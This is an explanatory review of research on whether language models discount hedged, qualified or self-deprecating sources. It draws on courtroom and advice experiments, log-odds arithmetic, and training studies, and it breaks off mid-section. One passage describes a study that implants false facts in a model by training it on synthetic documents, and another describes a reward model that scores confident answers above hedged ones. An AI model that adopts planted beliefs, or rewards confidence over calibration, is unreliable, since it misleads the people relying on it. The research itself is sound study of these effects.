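# Do language models learn to discount hedged or self-deprecating sources?

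## What it means to discount a modest source

People often judge how much a speaker knows by how sure the speaker sounds, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of sample answers, so they could learn the same habit. They now score job interviews, review research papers and summarize search results, all of which involve deciding how much to believe someone. A model with this habit would believe a source less for sounding unsure or admitting a weakness, which would be sensible in some cases but not in others.

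Suppose a building has a leak in one of two valves, and the caretaker goes to look. The caretaker could report the same finding in four ways:

- Plainly: "The leak is in the upper valve."
- With a hedge: "I think the leak is in the upper valve."
- With a stated limitation: "The leak is in the upper valve, though I couldn't test the lower one under pressure."
- With self-deprecation: "I'm no plumber, but the leak is in the upper valve."

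A *hedge* ("weakener" in some papers) is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, counted "I think", "maybe", "sort of" and "something like that" as hedges. A *booster*, or "strengthener", strengthens commitment to a claim. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely". A *stated limitation* is a source's specific admission of what its evidence or method cannot show. *Self-deprecation* is a source's description of its own competence as low.

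These wordings give a reader different information. "I think" expresses the caretaker's doubt about one claim. The remark that the lower valve is untested describes a gap in the inspection, and a reader can work out which conclusion it weakens (perhaps both valves leak). "I'm no plumber" describes the caretaker and leaves open whether finding this leak took a plumber's training or just looking.

Models respond to descriptions of competence. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) told models that someone had endorsed a particular answer. The models followed the endorsement more closely as the endorser's rank rose, from high-school student to professor or from medical student to board-certified physician. Models might similarly discount a source that talks itself down, but that needs its own test because the experimenters supplied the ranks in this study.

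When a language model marks a hedged answer down heavily, it probably isn't because the model misunderstands the hedge. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions such as "likely" and "almost certain". On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. Where their numbers differed from people's, they were mostly higher. For example, the models put "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people.

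### One claim or the whole source

Suppose the caretaker's report also says, without a hedge, "The boiler pressure is normal." A reader who becomes less sure about the valve because of "I think" is applying a *claim discount*, which is less belief in the hedged statement. A reader who also becomes less sure about the boiler pressure is applying a *source discount*, which is less belief in everything a source says because it hedged or admitted a limit somewhere.

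*Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), an analysis of how a court might weigh evidence, treats a source's credibility as an unknown separate from the truth of what the source asserts. Testimony raises belief in a claim when the source is credible but does little or nothing when the source has been discredited. Anything that lowers a source's credibility therefore affects the weight of every statement it makes.

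The trouble is that an honest hedge can point the other way. A caretaker who marks the doubtful findings as doubtful has more or less vouched for the rest. Paulo, Albuquerque and Bull (2019), in *Witnesses' verbal evaluation of certainty and uncertainty during investigative interviews*, showed 44 Portuguese psychology students a film of a bank robbery and interviewed them two days later. Details that came with a hedge were right 74% of the time and plain ones 89%, and leaving out the hedged details raised the accuracy of what remained. Anyone who distrusted a witness's plain statements because of an "I think" elsewhere would have been marking down the better part of the testimony. (The comparison is between statements by the same witness, though, so it doesn't settle whether people who hedge a lot are worse witnesses all round.)

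One odd remark can lower a model's belief in a source's other claims even when the source has a good record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village with two river forecasters, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10, and gave six models the full log. The models rated other claims that one of the forecasters endorsed, such as that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. Guan measured how much more the models believed such a claim when it came from the better forecaster. With the same record, that advantage was about 5 to 18 points smaller on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster credited a river spirit than when the forecaster claimed to read a marked post in the water.

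A variant in which the forecaster had only an intuitive sense of the river comes closer to modesty than crediting a spirit does. For two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, this account left an advantage of 10.5 and 11.4 points, compared with 14.3 and 14.1 for the spirit. A model may believe a source less simply because the source has no checkable method to point to. Guan also cites research in which children generalised incompetence across subjects but not expertise. A reader who did the same would draw broader conclusions from one admission of weakness than from one display of skill.

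### How large a discount is fair

A hedge usually carries information, so it can be right to believe a hedged claim less. The *fair discount* is how much less we should believe it, given how accurate the source actually is when it hedges. The natural unit for this discount is log-odds.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A claim at 50% has log-odds of 0, likelier claims have positive log-odds and less likely ones negative. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simple in these terms. In the form that *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) gives, the new odds equal the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim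 were false. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For a source that picks the right one of two answers with probability r, whichever answer is true, the ratio is r/(1 − r), and so:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(r / (1 − r))

Before the caretaker reports, a reader has no idea which of two valves is leaking, so the prior odds are 1:1 and the log-odds are 0. Suppose the caretaker is right 90% of the time when speaking plainly and 60% of the time when hedging. A plain report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which adds 2.20 to the log-odds and brings the reader to 90% confidence. A hedged report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds 0.41 and brings the reader to 60%. The fair discount for this caretaker's hedge is the difference in log-odds, 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79.

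Percentage points would be a poor unit because the same discount looks bigger or smaller depending on the reader's prior odds. At even odds, the hedge lowers the reader's confidence by 30 points. At odds of 4:1 against the upper valve, a plain report takes the reader to 69% and a hedged one to 27%, a difference of 42 points, but the discount in log-odds is still 1.79. The log-odds discount also doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses log(3r/(1 − r)) for questions with four options, assuming that a wrong source is equally likely to name any of the three wrong answers. The extra log 3 appears in both the plain and the hedged figure, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

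A model can discount a hedged report too much or too little. If it disregards the report and stays at 50%, it has applied a discount of 2.20 in log-odds, which is 0.41 too much. If it falls to 40%, it has treated "I think it's the upper valve" as evidence for the lower one. If it ignores only the hedge, it ends up 90% sure of something that is right 60% of the time. Its discount is then 1.79 too small, an error more than four times as large as the one from disregarding the report. So whether a model discounts a hedged report doesn't by itself show whether it treats the report fairly.

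The same arithmetic gives the fair source discount, using the accuracy of the *unhedged* claims. If a caretaker's plain statements are right 90% of the time in reports without a hedge and 85% in reports with one, the fair source discount is 0.46. If they are right 90% of the time in both, the discount is zero.

The witnesses whom Paulo and colleagues interviewed were right about 89% of plain details and 74% of hedged ones, which would justify discounting a hedged detail by about 1.04 in log-odds. Details that the witnesses said they were absolutely sure of, when the interviewer asked, were right 95% of the time, which is worth about 0.85 more than a plain statement. Gustafsson and colleagues, who interviewed 22 students about a film of a stabbing, found that each hedge in a statement lowered the log-odds of its being right by 0.64. The figure fell to 0.35 when the analysis also included pauses,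 filler words and the witness's own confidence rating. Someone who has already discounted a statement for a long pause should therefore discount it less for the "maybe" that follows.

None of these numbers transfers to another source. How much to discount a source depends on its *calibration*, the match between how sure it says it is and how often it is right, which may be poor. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied a related question in 13 language models, whether a model's hedges match its inner confidence. They estimated that confidence from how often the model's repeated answers contradicted one another. Average confidence differed little from one hedge to another, and it shifted between kinds of task. If a model writes "perhaps" and "probably" with much the same confidence, a reader has little reason to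 treat the two differently.

Some evidence suggests that small models react too weakly to information about a source. Guo and colleagues told two of them, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, that a predictor with a stated accuracy favoured a given answer. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the answer, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. These models are tiny by current standards and a stated percentage isn't a hedge, so the result makes under-reaction a serious possibility but doesn't show how a leading model would treat the caretaker.

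### How models learn, and where they weigh sources

Most of what a language model learns comes from *pretraining*. A model is a large network of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, a program feeds it enormous amounts of text from websites, books and other writing, has it predict each next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody labels which writers were right. The model learns whatever patterns help prediction, including how people reply to one another. If "I'm no expert, but" tends to come before a correction in online discussions, a model that predicts well will give a correction a higher probability after that phrase.

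A pretrained model continues text, so developers use *preference training* to make it a more useful assistant. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If one answer scores R points higher than the alternatives and the penalty has weight β, the ideal outcome adds R/β to that answer's log-odds. Guo and colleagues ran a toy version with R = 1 and β = 0.6, an increase of about 1.67. They rewarded a small network equally for following hints from an informative source and a worthless one, and afterwards it followed the worthless source too, though less strongly. If raters reward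 answers for sounding sure, the effect might spread just as indiscriminately.

An *AI judge* is a language model used to grade or compare texts, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Some judges get extra training on human ratings, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that these inherit the raters' biases. Judges have also had biases of their own, the best known being a preference that depends on which answer comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model and 12 to 15% of those of stronger ones. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026, but sentiment and authority still sway them. A hedged answer may score lower because the judge rates it less likely to be true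 or because the judge favors crisp prose, so the score alone doesn't show how far the judge believes the answer.

*Retrieved evidence* consists of documents that a search system fetches and places in a model's input for it to answer from. Most AI search tools work like this. The model must combine its own prior leaning with statements from several unfamiliar sources, some of them hedged. Small changes of wording can affect the result. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that in 13 of 15 set-ups the same information moved a model's belief less after "someone said" than after "you learned". When Guo and colleagues put a hint inside a mock retrieved passage and added an explicit warning not to trust it, the hint's effect dropped by about 1 to 2 units of log-odds but stayed well above zero.

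Any claim that models are unfair to modest sources must answer three questions. The first is whether models discount these sources at all, giving the same content less belief or a lower mark when it comes with a hedge or an admission. The second is whether the discount is larger than is fair, which can't be judged without knowing how often the source is right when it hedges. Jhang, for example, had no such figure and drew no conclusion about whether the models moved too little or too much. The third is whether the discount came from human habits, through the text or the ratings, or from a more direct cause, such as an instruction to prefer decisive answers. Finding the same discount in people doesn't settle the third question, since people and models may both be responding correctly to the evidence.

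## What experiments on people show about admitting limits

People often think less of a source that sounds unsure. In some experiments, though, sounding unsure does no harm or even helps, for instance after a confident speaker makes a mistake. If language models learned to discount modest sources by imitating people, they should have learned these exceptions too. The human evidence therefore supports more specific predictions than a general penalty for hedging.

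### Unsure witnesses and cautious advisers

Conley, O'Barr and Lind's team began the classic courtroom experiment by taping more than 150 hours of real trials in Durham, North Carolina (*The Power of Language*, 1978). Some witnesses filled their answers with hedges, "uh"s, polite "sir"s and statements that rose at the end like questions. They might say "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" instead of "Twenty minutes." The researchers called this style "powerless" because poor and less educated witnesses were the most likely to use it, and women used it more often than men.

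The team then had actors record the same testimony in both styles, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5. The woman's average truthfulness rating fell from 3.70 in the plain style to 1.88 in the powerless one, and her competence rating fell from 2.61 to 0.85. The man's truthfulness rating fell from 4.24 to 2.86 and his competence rating from 2.44 to 0.18. These drops are big, given that the facts were identical, although on average the students still leaned towards believing every witness.

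Each powerless tape had about 20 more hedges than its plain counterpart, but it also had at least 33 more hesitations and more than 30 boosters such as "definitely" and "surely", while the plain tapes had no boosters. So we can't tell how much of the drop in the students' ratings of the witness came from the hedges. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) came closer to isolating the effect of hedges, with another simulated trial that focused on hedges and hesitations. Speakers who used few of either seemed the most authoritative and attractive, and the wording also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was.

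Neither experiment shows that the penalty was unfair. Paulo's and Gustafsson's teams found that real witnesses are less accurate when they hedge, and a student who hears only one tape can't know that an experimenter chose the speaking style.

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) comes closer to showing that people make a mistake. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One gave moderate, fairly well-calibrated estimates, and the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. In each experiment the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, because they took extreme estimates as a sign of knowledge. In the third, the adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

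Price and Stone explain this preference with the confidence heuristic, which can mislead people. Suppose seven of ten stocks rise, and one adviser gave each stock a 70% chance of rising while another gave each 95%. Both predicted the right direction for seven stocks, so they know equally much. But an investor who takes the second adviser at face value adds 2.94 to the log-odds of each rise, when the record supports adding only 0.85.

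People make some allowance for overconfident advisers. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants scaled down advice from advisers who were always very sure, but by much less than they should have. They also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one judgment to the next, even though those changes were highly predictive. The first error concerns an adviser's general confidence and the second concerns confidence in particular answers, which is close to the distinction between a source discount and a claim discount.

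According to *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, trusting confident people can be a justified heuristic when everyone shares a goal, as on a hiring committee. But it leaves people vulnerable to anyone who gains by faking confidence, such as an influencer selling something. It also depends on people reporting their confidence honestly and accurately, which they may not do on complicated subjects where experts are more cautious than people with a superficial grasp.

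In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than 2 million tweets about scientific findings and found that users shared the more uncertain ones less often. In an experiment, people were also less likely to say they would share high-uncertainty messages than low-uncertainty ones. These results don't show that people believe hedged messages less, since someone could accept a cautious claim and still find it too dull to share.

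### What happens after a mistake

A confident speaker who turns out to be wrong can seem less credible than an unsure one. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this, which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. When the witness made no visible error, the students found the sure one more credible. When the witness got the time of a campus theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the sure one less credible. An unsure prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

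In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They sided with the confident witness at first, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something else they did that day. Jarrett doesn't report how large either effect was, and the first experiment had a small sample of 48 readers spread over four transcripts, but the reversal appeared in both experiments.

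By Bayes' rule, too, a confident mistake should reduce trust in a witness more than a hedged one. Suppose a listener thinks that a witness is either well calibrated or a bluffer. A calibrated witness is right 95% of the time when sure and 60% of the time when unsure, while a bluffer is right 60% of the time regardless. A confident mistake has a probability of 5% from the calibrated witness and 40% from the bluffer, so it multiplies the odds that the witness is a bluffer by 8. A hedged mistake has a probability of 40% from either, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

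MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue from two further experiments that people assume confidence goes with accuracy until they see evidence of how the two are related in a particular speaker, and then rely on that evidence. Young children don't seem to make this adjustment. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged 5 and 6 gave more credit to informants who were confident or accurate, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

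The preference for overconfident financial advisers seems at first to conflict with this account. One possible explanation is that overconfidence is easier to notice in the transcript, where one confident statement gives a time that is clearly wrong. To notice that an adviser's 95% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, people have to follow several forecasts and count how many were right.

How much a listener reflects also matters. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with low scores took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty made sense in the situation. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied across predictions, which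 could help them even if their average confidence fell. A forecaster who is sure about some games and doubtful about others seems to be judging each game separately.

### Vague doubt, ranges and specific flaws

How a source expresses uncertainty can matter more than how uncertain it is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues had 1,122 people read a short text containing an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

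| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Cohen's *d* expresses such differences as the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The vague warning lowered trust in the number by 0.75 but trust in the writers by only 0.28. The range had no statistically significant effect on either. When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with the unemployment figure alone, the loss of trust in the writers didn't reappear.

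Some of the lost trust in the number may have been deserved, because the range showed that the estimate was good to within about 5%, while "somewhat" could mean almost anything. But the second experiment also varied the size of the doubt. Some readers saw a range half as wide or twice as wide, and others read that the number could be "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. This made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. People were a little more trusting when the doubt was small than when it was medium (*d* = 0.23 for trust in the number), but no less trusting when it was large. Readers seem to have noticed the warning but paid much less attention to how large the doubt was, which a fair discount would depend on heavily.

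In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested the same contrast on 10,519 people in 12 countries at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a very wide range, 10% to 34%, slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it, while a vague warning could lower both.

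Small hedges may not harm credibility in this kind of text. Kerr and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which words such as "estimated" and "around" left trust unchanged, and others in which "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible. These findings seem to conflict with the courtroom results, but the spoken testimony contained 22 hedges in nine and a half minutes, mixed with "uh"s, which is far more hedging than one "around" in a news story.

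A specific admission can be safer than a general one. Kerr and colleagues also mention an experiment in which readers learned that an estimate of UK economic output was likely to change as updated information came in, and their trust in the source of the estimate didn't fall. That caveat gives a routine reason for the doubt, whereas "it could be higher or lower" leaves readers to supply their own.

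Admitting faults in one's own work can even help. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies, with 702 people in total, in which researchers who criticized their own work and intended to reform it came across as more trustworthy and credible than researchers who did not. In the second study, the difference came largely from the ratings of researchers who offered no self-criticism, so staying quiet about a problem may lower trust more than admitting it raises trust.

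Admitting limits can also have opposite effects on how competent and how honest a source seems. Stavrova and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that scientists who communicated uncertainty seemed less competent but more honest. A study that measures only one of these traits will therefore find only the penalty or only the gain, and neither rating shows how far people believed the claim.

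In a 2008 experiment on cancer news, Jakob Jensen found that readers trusted scientists more when a story's caveats came from the researchers themselves rather than from outsiders. When a critic points out a weakness, readers may think the researchers missed or hid it.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of persuasion research found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided ones. Most honest admissions of a limitation are of the second type. For example, the caretaker who couldn't test the lower valve under pressure can report that, but can't answer the doubt it raises.

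### Experts, and people who talk themselves down

Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported in 2010 that expert reviewers persuaded people more when they expressed uncertainty, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. They argued that the mismatch between expertise and certainty caught readers' interest. But a direct replication of their restaurant-review experiment, with 1,018 people, didn't find this pattern. Certainty made the expert reviewer more persuasive (*d* = 0.28), while its effect for the non-expert was smaller and could have been chance (*d* = 0.10). The reported advantage for experts who express uncertainty is therefore a weak basis for a prediction.

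Expertise may still change, in some other way, how much hedging hurts a speaker. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hedges on how authoritative a speaker seemed depended on the speaker's expertise. Expertise also changed how hesitations affected listeners' attitudes to the message.

A more dependable condition may be whether the listener can check the reasoning. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgment. Someone who knows the answer to a logic puzzle can sometimes win others over by explaining it, even timidly. But when people judge which of two faces looks familiar, for example, there is little to explain, so listeners have little besides the speaker's confidence to judge by. The confidence heuristic should therefore have the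 most influence on matters of judgment.

None of these experiments isolates self-deprecation, such as saying "I'm no plumber". The closest classic study, Elliot Aronson's 1966 pratfall experiment, is only loosely related. Students listened to a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. Hearing the contestant spill coffee made them like a brilliant contestant more and a mediocre one less. But spilling coffee is an accident unrelated to quiz ability, while "I'm no plumber" is a deliberate statement about the relevant skill. Liking someone is also different from believing them. At most, the study suggests that showing fallibility is safer for a source whose ability is already clear.

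### Reactions to hedged AI answers

When people have little else to go on, they treat an AI system's hedges much as they treat a person's. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…", and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The participants were bilingual in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 for each language, and each did half the task in English. They relied on answers with boosters (words that express confidence) about 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, and relied less on hedged answers. They relied on plain answers even more often than boosted ones, so the safest style may be to say nothing about confidence.

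The Japanese-English speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This adjustment is sensible in principle, because speakers of Japanese use "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, so those words are weaker evidence of doubt.

Whether people should discount an AI's hedges depends on the AI. Rathi and colleagues had three models from 2024 answer exam questions with an expression of confidence in each answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used boosters. Two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever they used, which would make the fair discount for their hedges roughly zero. Anyone who trusted a Llama model's "I think" less than its "definitely" was reacting to decoration. (The exam questions and the geography questions were different sets, so the comparison is a rough one.)

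The penalty for hedging disappeared when people could read the AI's reasoning. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a scene. The explanation used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral wording such as "likely", or boosters such as "definitely". Tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or said they would trust the system. But compared with neutral wording, a confident tone reduced the odds that a reader would report an error in the reasoning by about 39% (a drop of 0.49 in log-odds).

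The two results fit the idea that tone matters most when a listener can't evaluate the content. The geography players saw no content, whereas the readers of moral judgments had an explanation and their own opinion of the case. But Park and colleagues also found that people may overlook more mistakes from a confident source even when they trust it no more than a hedged one, a problem that a trust rating would miss.

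### What a model with these habits would do

A language model that had absorbed human habits along with their exceptions should react to sources in these ways:

- If it has no record of a source's accuracy and can't check the claim, it believes a plain statement more than a hedged one. Given two forecasters, it prefers the overconfident one to the calibrated one.
- A vague warning costs a source more than a numerical range. Most of the loss falls on the number itself, with little or none on the source's other statements.
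- Changing "slightly" to "a lot" in the warning makes little difference.
- Once two sources have both made a mistake, the model sides with the one that was less sure.
- A source that is sure of some claims and doubtful of others seems more expert than one that is equally sure of everything.
- A researcher who admits a flaw loses marks for competence but gains some for honesty, and does better overall than one who ignores the flaw.
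- Hedges matter less when the text gives reasons that the model can follow and check.

The human experiments don't support a firm prediction about self-deprecation. The pratfall study hints that saying "I'm no expert" should do less harm to a source with an obvious record of success, but the study tested spilling coffee, which is very different from disclaiming expertise.

A model could pass several of these tests without having copied people. Siding with the less confident source after a mistake is good reasoning, and so is giving weight to reasons that can be checked. Ignoring the difference between "slightly" and "a lot", or preferring an overconfident forecaster whose record is available, would look much more like a habit copied from people. A model might also show the penalties without the exceptions, trusting the more confident source even after both have been wrong. It would then be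 judging sources less like an adult than like the five- and six-year-olds, who noticed confidence and accuracy but not whether the two went together.

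## How training could teach the habit

A language model could learn to discount modest sources at two points in its training. In pretraining, it might learn that hedged or self-deprecating statements tend not to fit the rest of what it reads, and discounting them could be fair if they really are less accurate. In preference training, it might learn that people give hedged answers lower marks, but those marks would reflect the raters' taste in prose as well as the truth of the answers.

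### Learning which sources to absorb

A model may be able to work out during pretraining which writers are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the idea on Pythia, a small open model, by giving it extra training in two stages:

1. The model read definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is a made-up name for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. In separate documents, the model read questions and answers about xyz. For one tag the answers always fitted the definition (xyz was a queen), and for the other tag they never did.
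2. The model read definitions of new names, some with each tag, and no questions about them.

The researchers then asked about the new names, counting an answer as right if it matched the definition. The model did better on names that came with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly who a name stood for.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict the wording of reliable and unreliable definitions equally well, so it hadn't skipped the unreliable ones, but it used those less when answering. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

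They found a partial explanation in the small adjustments that training makes to a model's weights. When a definition had the reliable tag, the adjustment from reading it pointed more closely in the same direction as the adjustment from reading the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. It is unclear why the two adjustments line up.

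The strength of the effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When definitions with either tag were right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When definitions with one tag were right 95% of the time and those with the other 5%, the model discounted the less reliable source strongly enough to override direct evidence about a claim. It absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones.

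A hedge is a much weaker cue than these tags. The witnesses Paulo and colleagues interviewed were only 15 points less accurate on hedged details than on plain ones, whereas the gap between the tags in the main experiment was 100 points. The experiment shows that a model can learn a cue to reliability from scratch, but it didn't test hedges, and a model might learn very little from a cue as weak as a hedge.

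Three other results limit what we can conclude about modest sources:

- Definitions with a brand-new tag did even better than those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly whom a name stood for. They couldn't explain this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between two sources than of extra trust in the good one.
- While the model answered questions, a simple classifier that read its internal activity couldn't tell which tag a name's definition had carried. If hedges work the same way, a model might know a hedged fact less well without keeping any record of the hedge.
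- The effect didn't appear when the researchers put the definitions in the prompt, right before the questions. It concerns what a model absorbs during training, which could differ from how it weighs a job applicant's answer or a search result that it is reading.

The effect grew with model size and appeared in several other models, including one the researchers trained from scratch on a toy number task. All of these experiments used artificial data.

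### Warnings that don't stick

Real text uses words a model already knows, so the model shouldn't need to learn from experience to doubt a claim labelled "this is false". Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much such words matter in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. These false facts ranged from plausible (a golfer turned down a move to a rival league) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

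In one version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the warning also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy when the researchers asked, but it didn't apply that judgment while learning from them.

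How authoritative the sources seemed made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model believed the false facts about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests. But that change also made the documents more generic, so belief may have dropped because they were less detailed, not because they sounded less authoritative.

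These results seem to conflict with the tag experiment, possibly because the training data differed. Pythia's data showed which tag was unreliable, because that tag's definitions repeatedly failed to fit the answers. Llama was trained on thousands of documents that agreed with one another and carried the same warning, but none showed that the warning was correct. A cue may affect learning only if using it helps the model predict other text. Krasheninnikov's team also tried "is" and "is not" in place of random tags, without the first stage. The model did better with the "is" statements on questions about whom a name stood for, but not on questions about facts such as the person's country.

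If a model can learn a claim as true despite an explicit warning that it is false, a "perhaps" in front of the claim may make little difference. The model would then learn a hedged claim as if it were a plain one, and discount it too little. This is an inference, because neither team trained a model on hedged statements.

### Who hedges online

Pretraining could also teach a model what sort of person hedges. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 answer openings to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and let models complete the answer. GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after hedges and 40% after boosters (expressions of certainty), although the researchers had expected boosters to help, if anything. On one set of questions, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

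The loss came mostly from boosters with verbs such as "realize", which presuppose that a statement is true. The gap was also smaller in GPT-4, a more capable model, which was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after boosters on the same trivia set.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues counted such phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites that was part of a popular pretraining collection:

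| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

If questions and answers made up equal amounts of text, about 66% of these hedges would come from answers, compared with 27% of the boosters. People who ask for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who answer write things like "I think this should work for you". Many of these hedges express politeness rather than doubt. Even "100%" expressed certainty in only three of 100 uses that the researchers read from this collection, and 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

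A model that imitates this text could learn to associate hedging with knowledgeable people, which is the opposite of the confidence heuristic. The association might also vary by type of text, since a forum where experts politely correct beginners is very different from a courtroom transcript.

The experiment, though, measured how well a model finishes its own answer, not how much weight it gives to someone else's. GPT-3 also seemed to treat the hedges partly as expressions of real uncertainty. It gave better answers after a hedge without becoming more confident in them. It spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its top answer, and on three of the four question sets it gave slightly less probability to the correct answers it produced.

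Developers can also write training text in which hedges are more informative. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples a model's answers several times, adds hedges that match how consistent the answers are, and trains the model on the result. This is meant to make the model's own hedges meaningful, but a model could learn to do that without getting better at interpreting other people's hedges.

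### What the raters preferred

Preference training gives a more direct reason to expect a bias. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced how models' use of hedges changed during training. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained model and a version trained on example answers both used more hedges than boosters, but the version with preference training used more boosters. The LLaMA-2 models changed in the same direction.

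The researchers then tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. They paired questions about capital cities with openings such as "I think it's" and recorded the scores. Plain openings averaged 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

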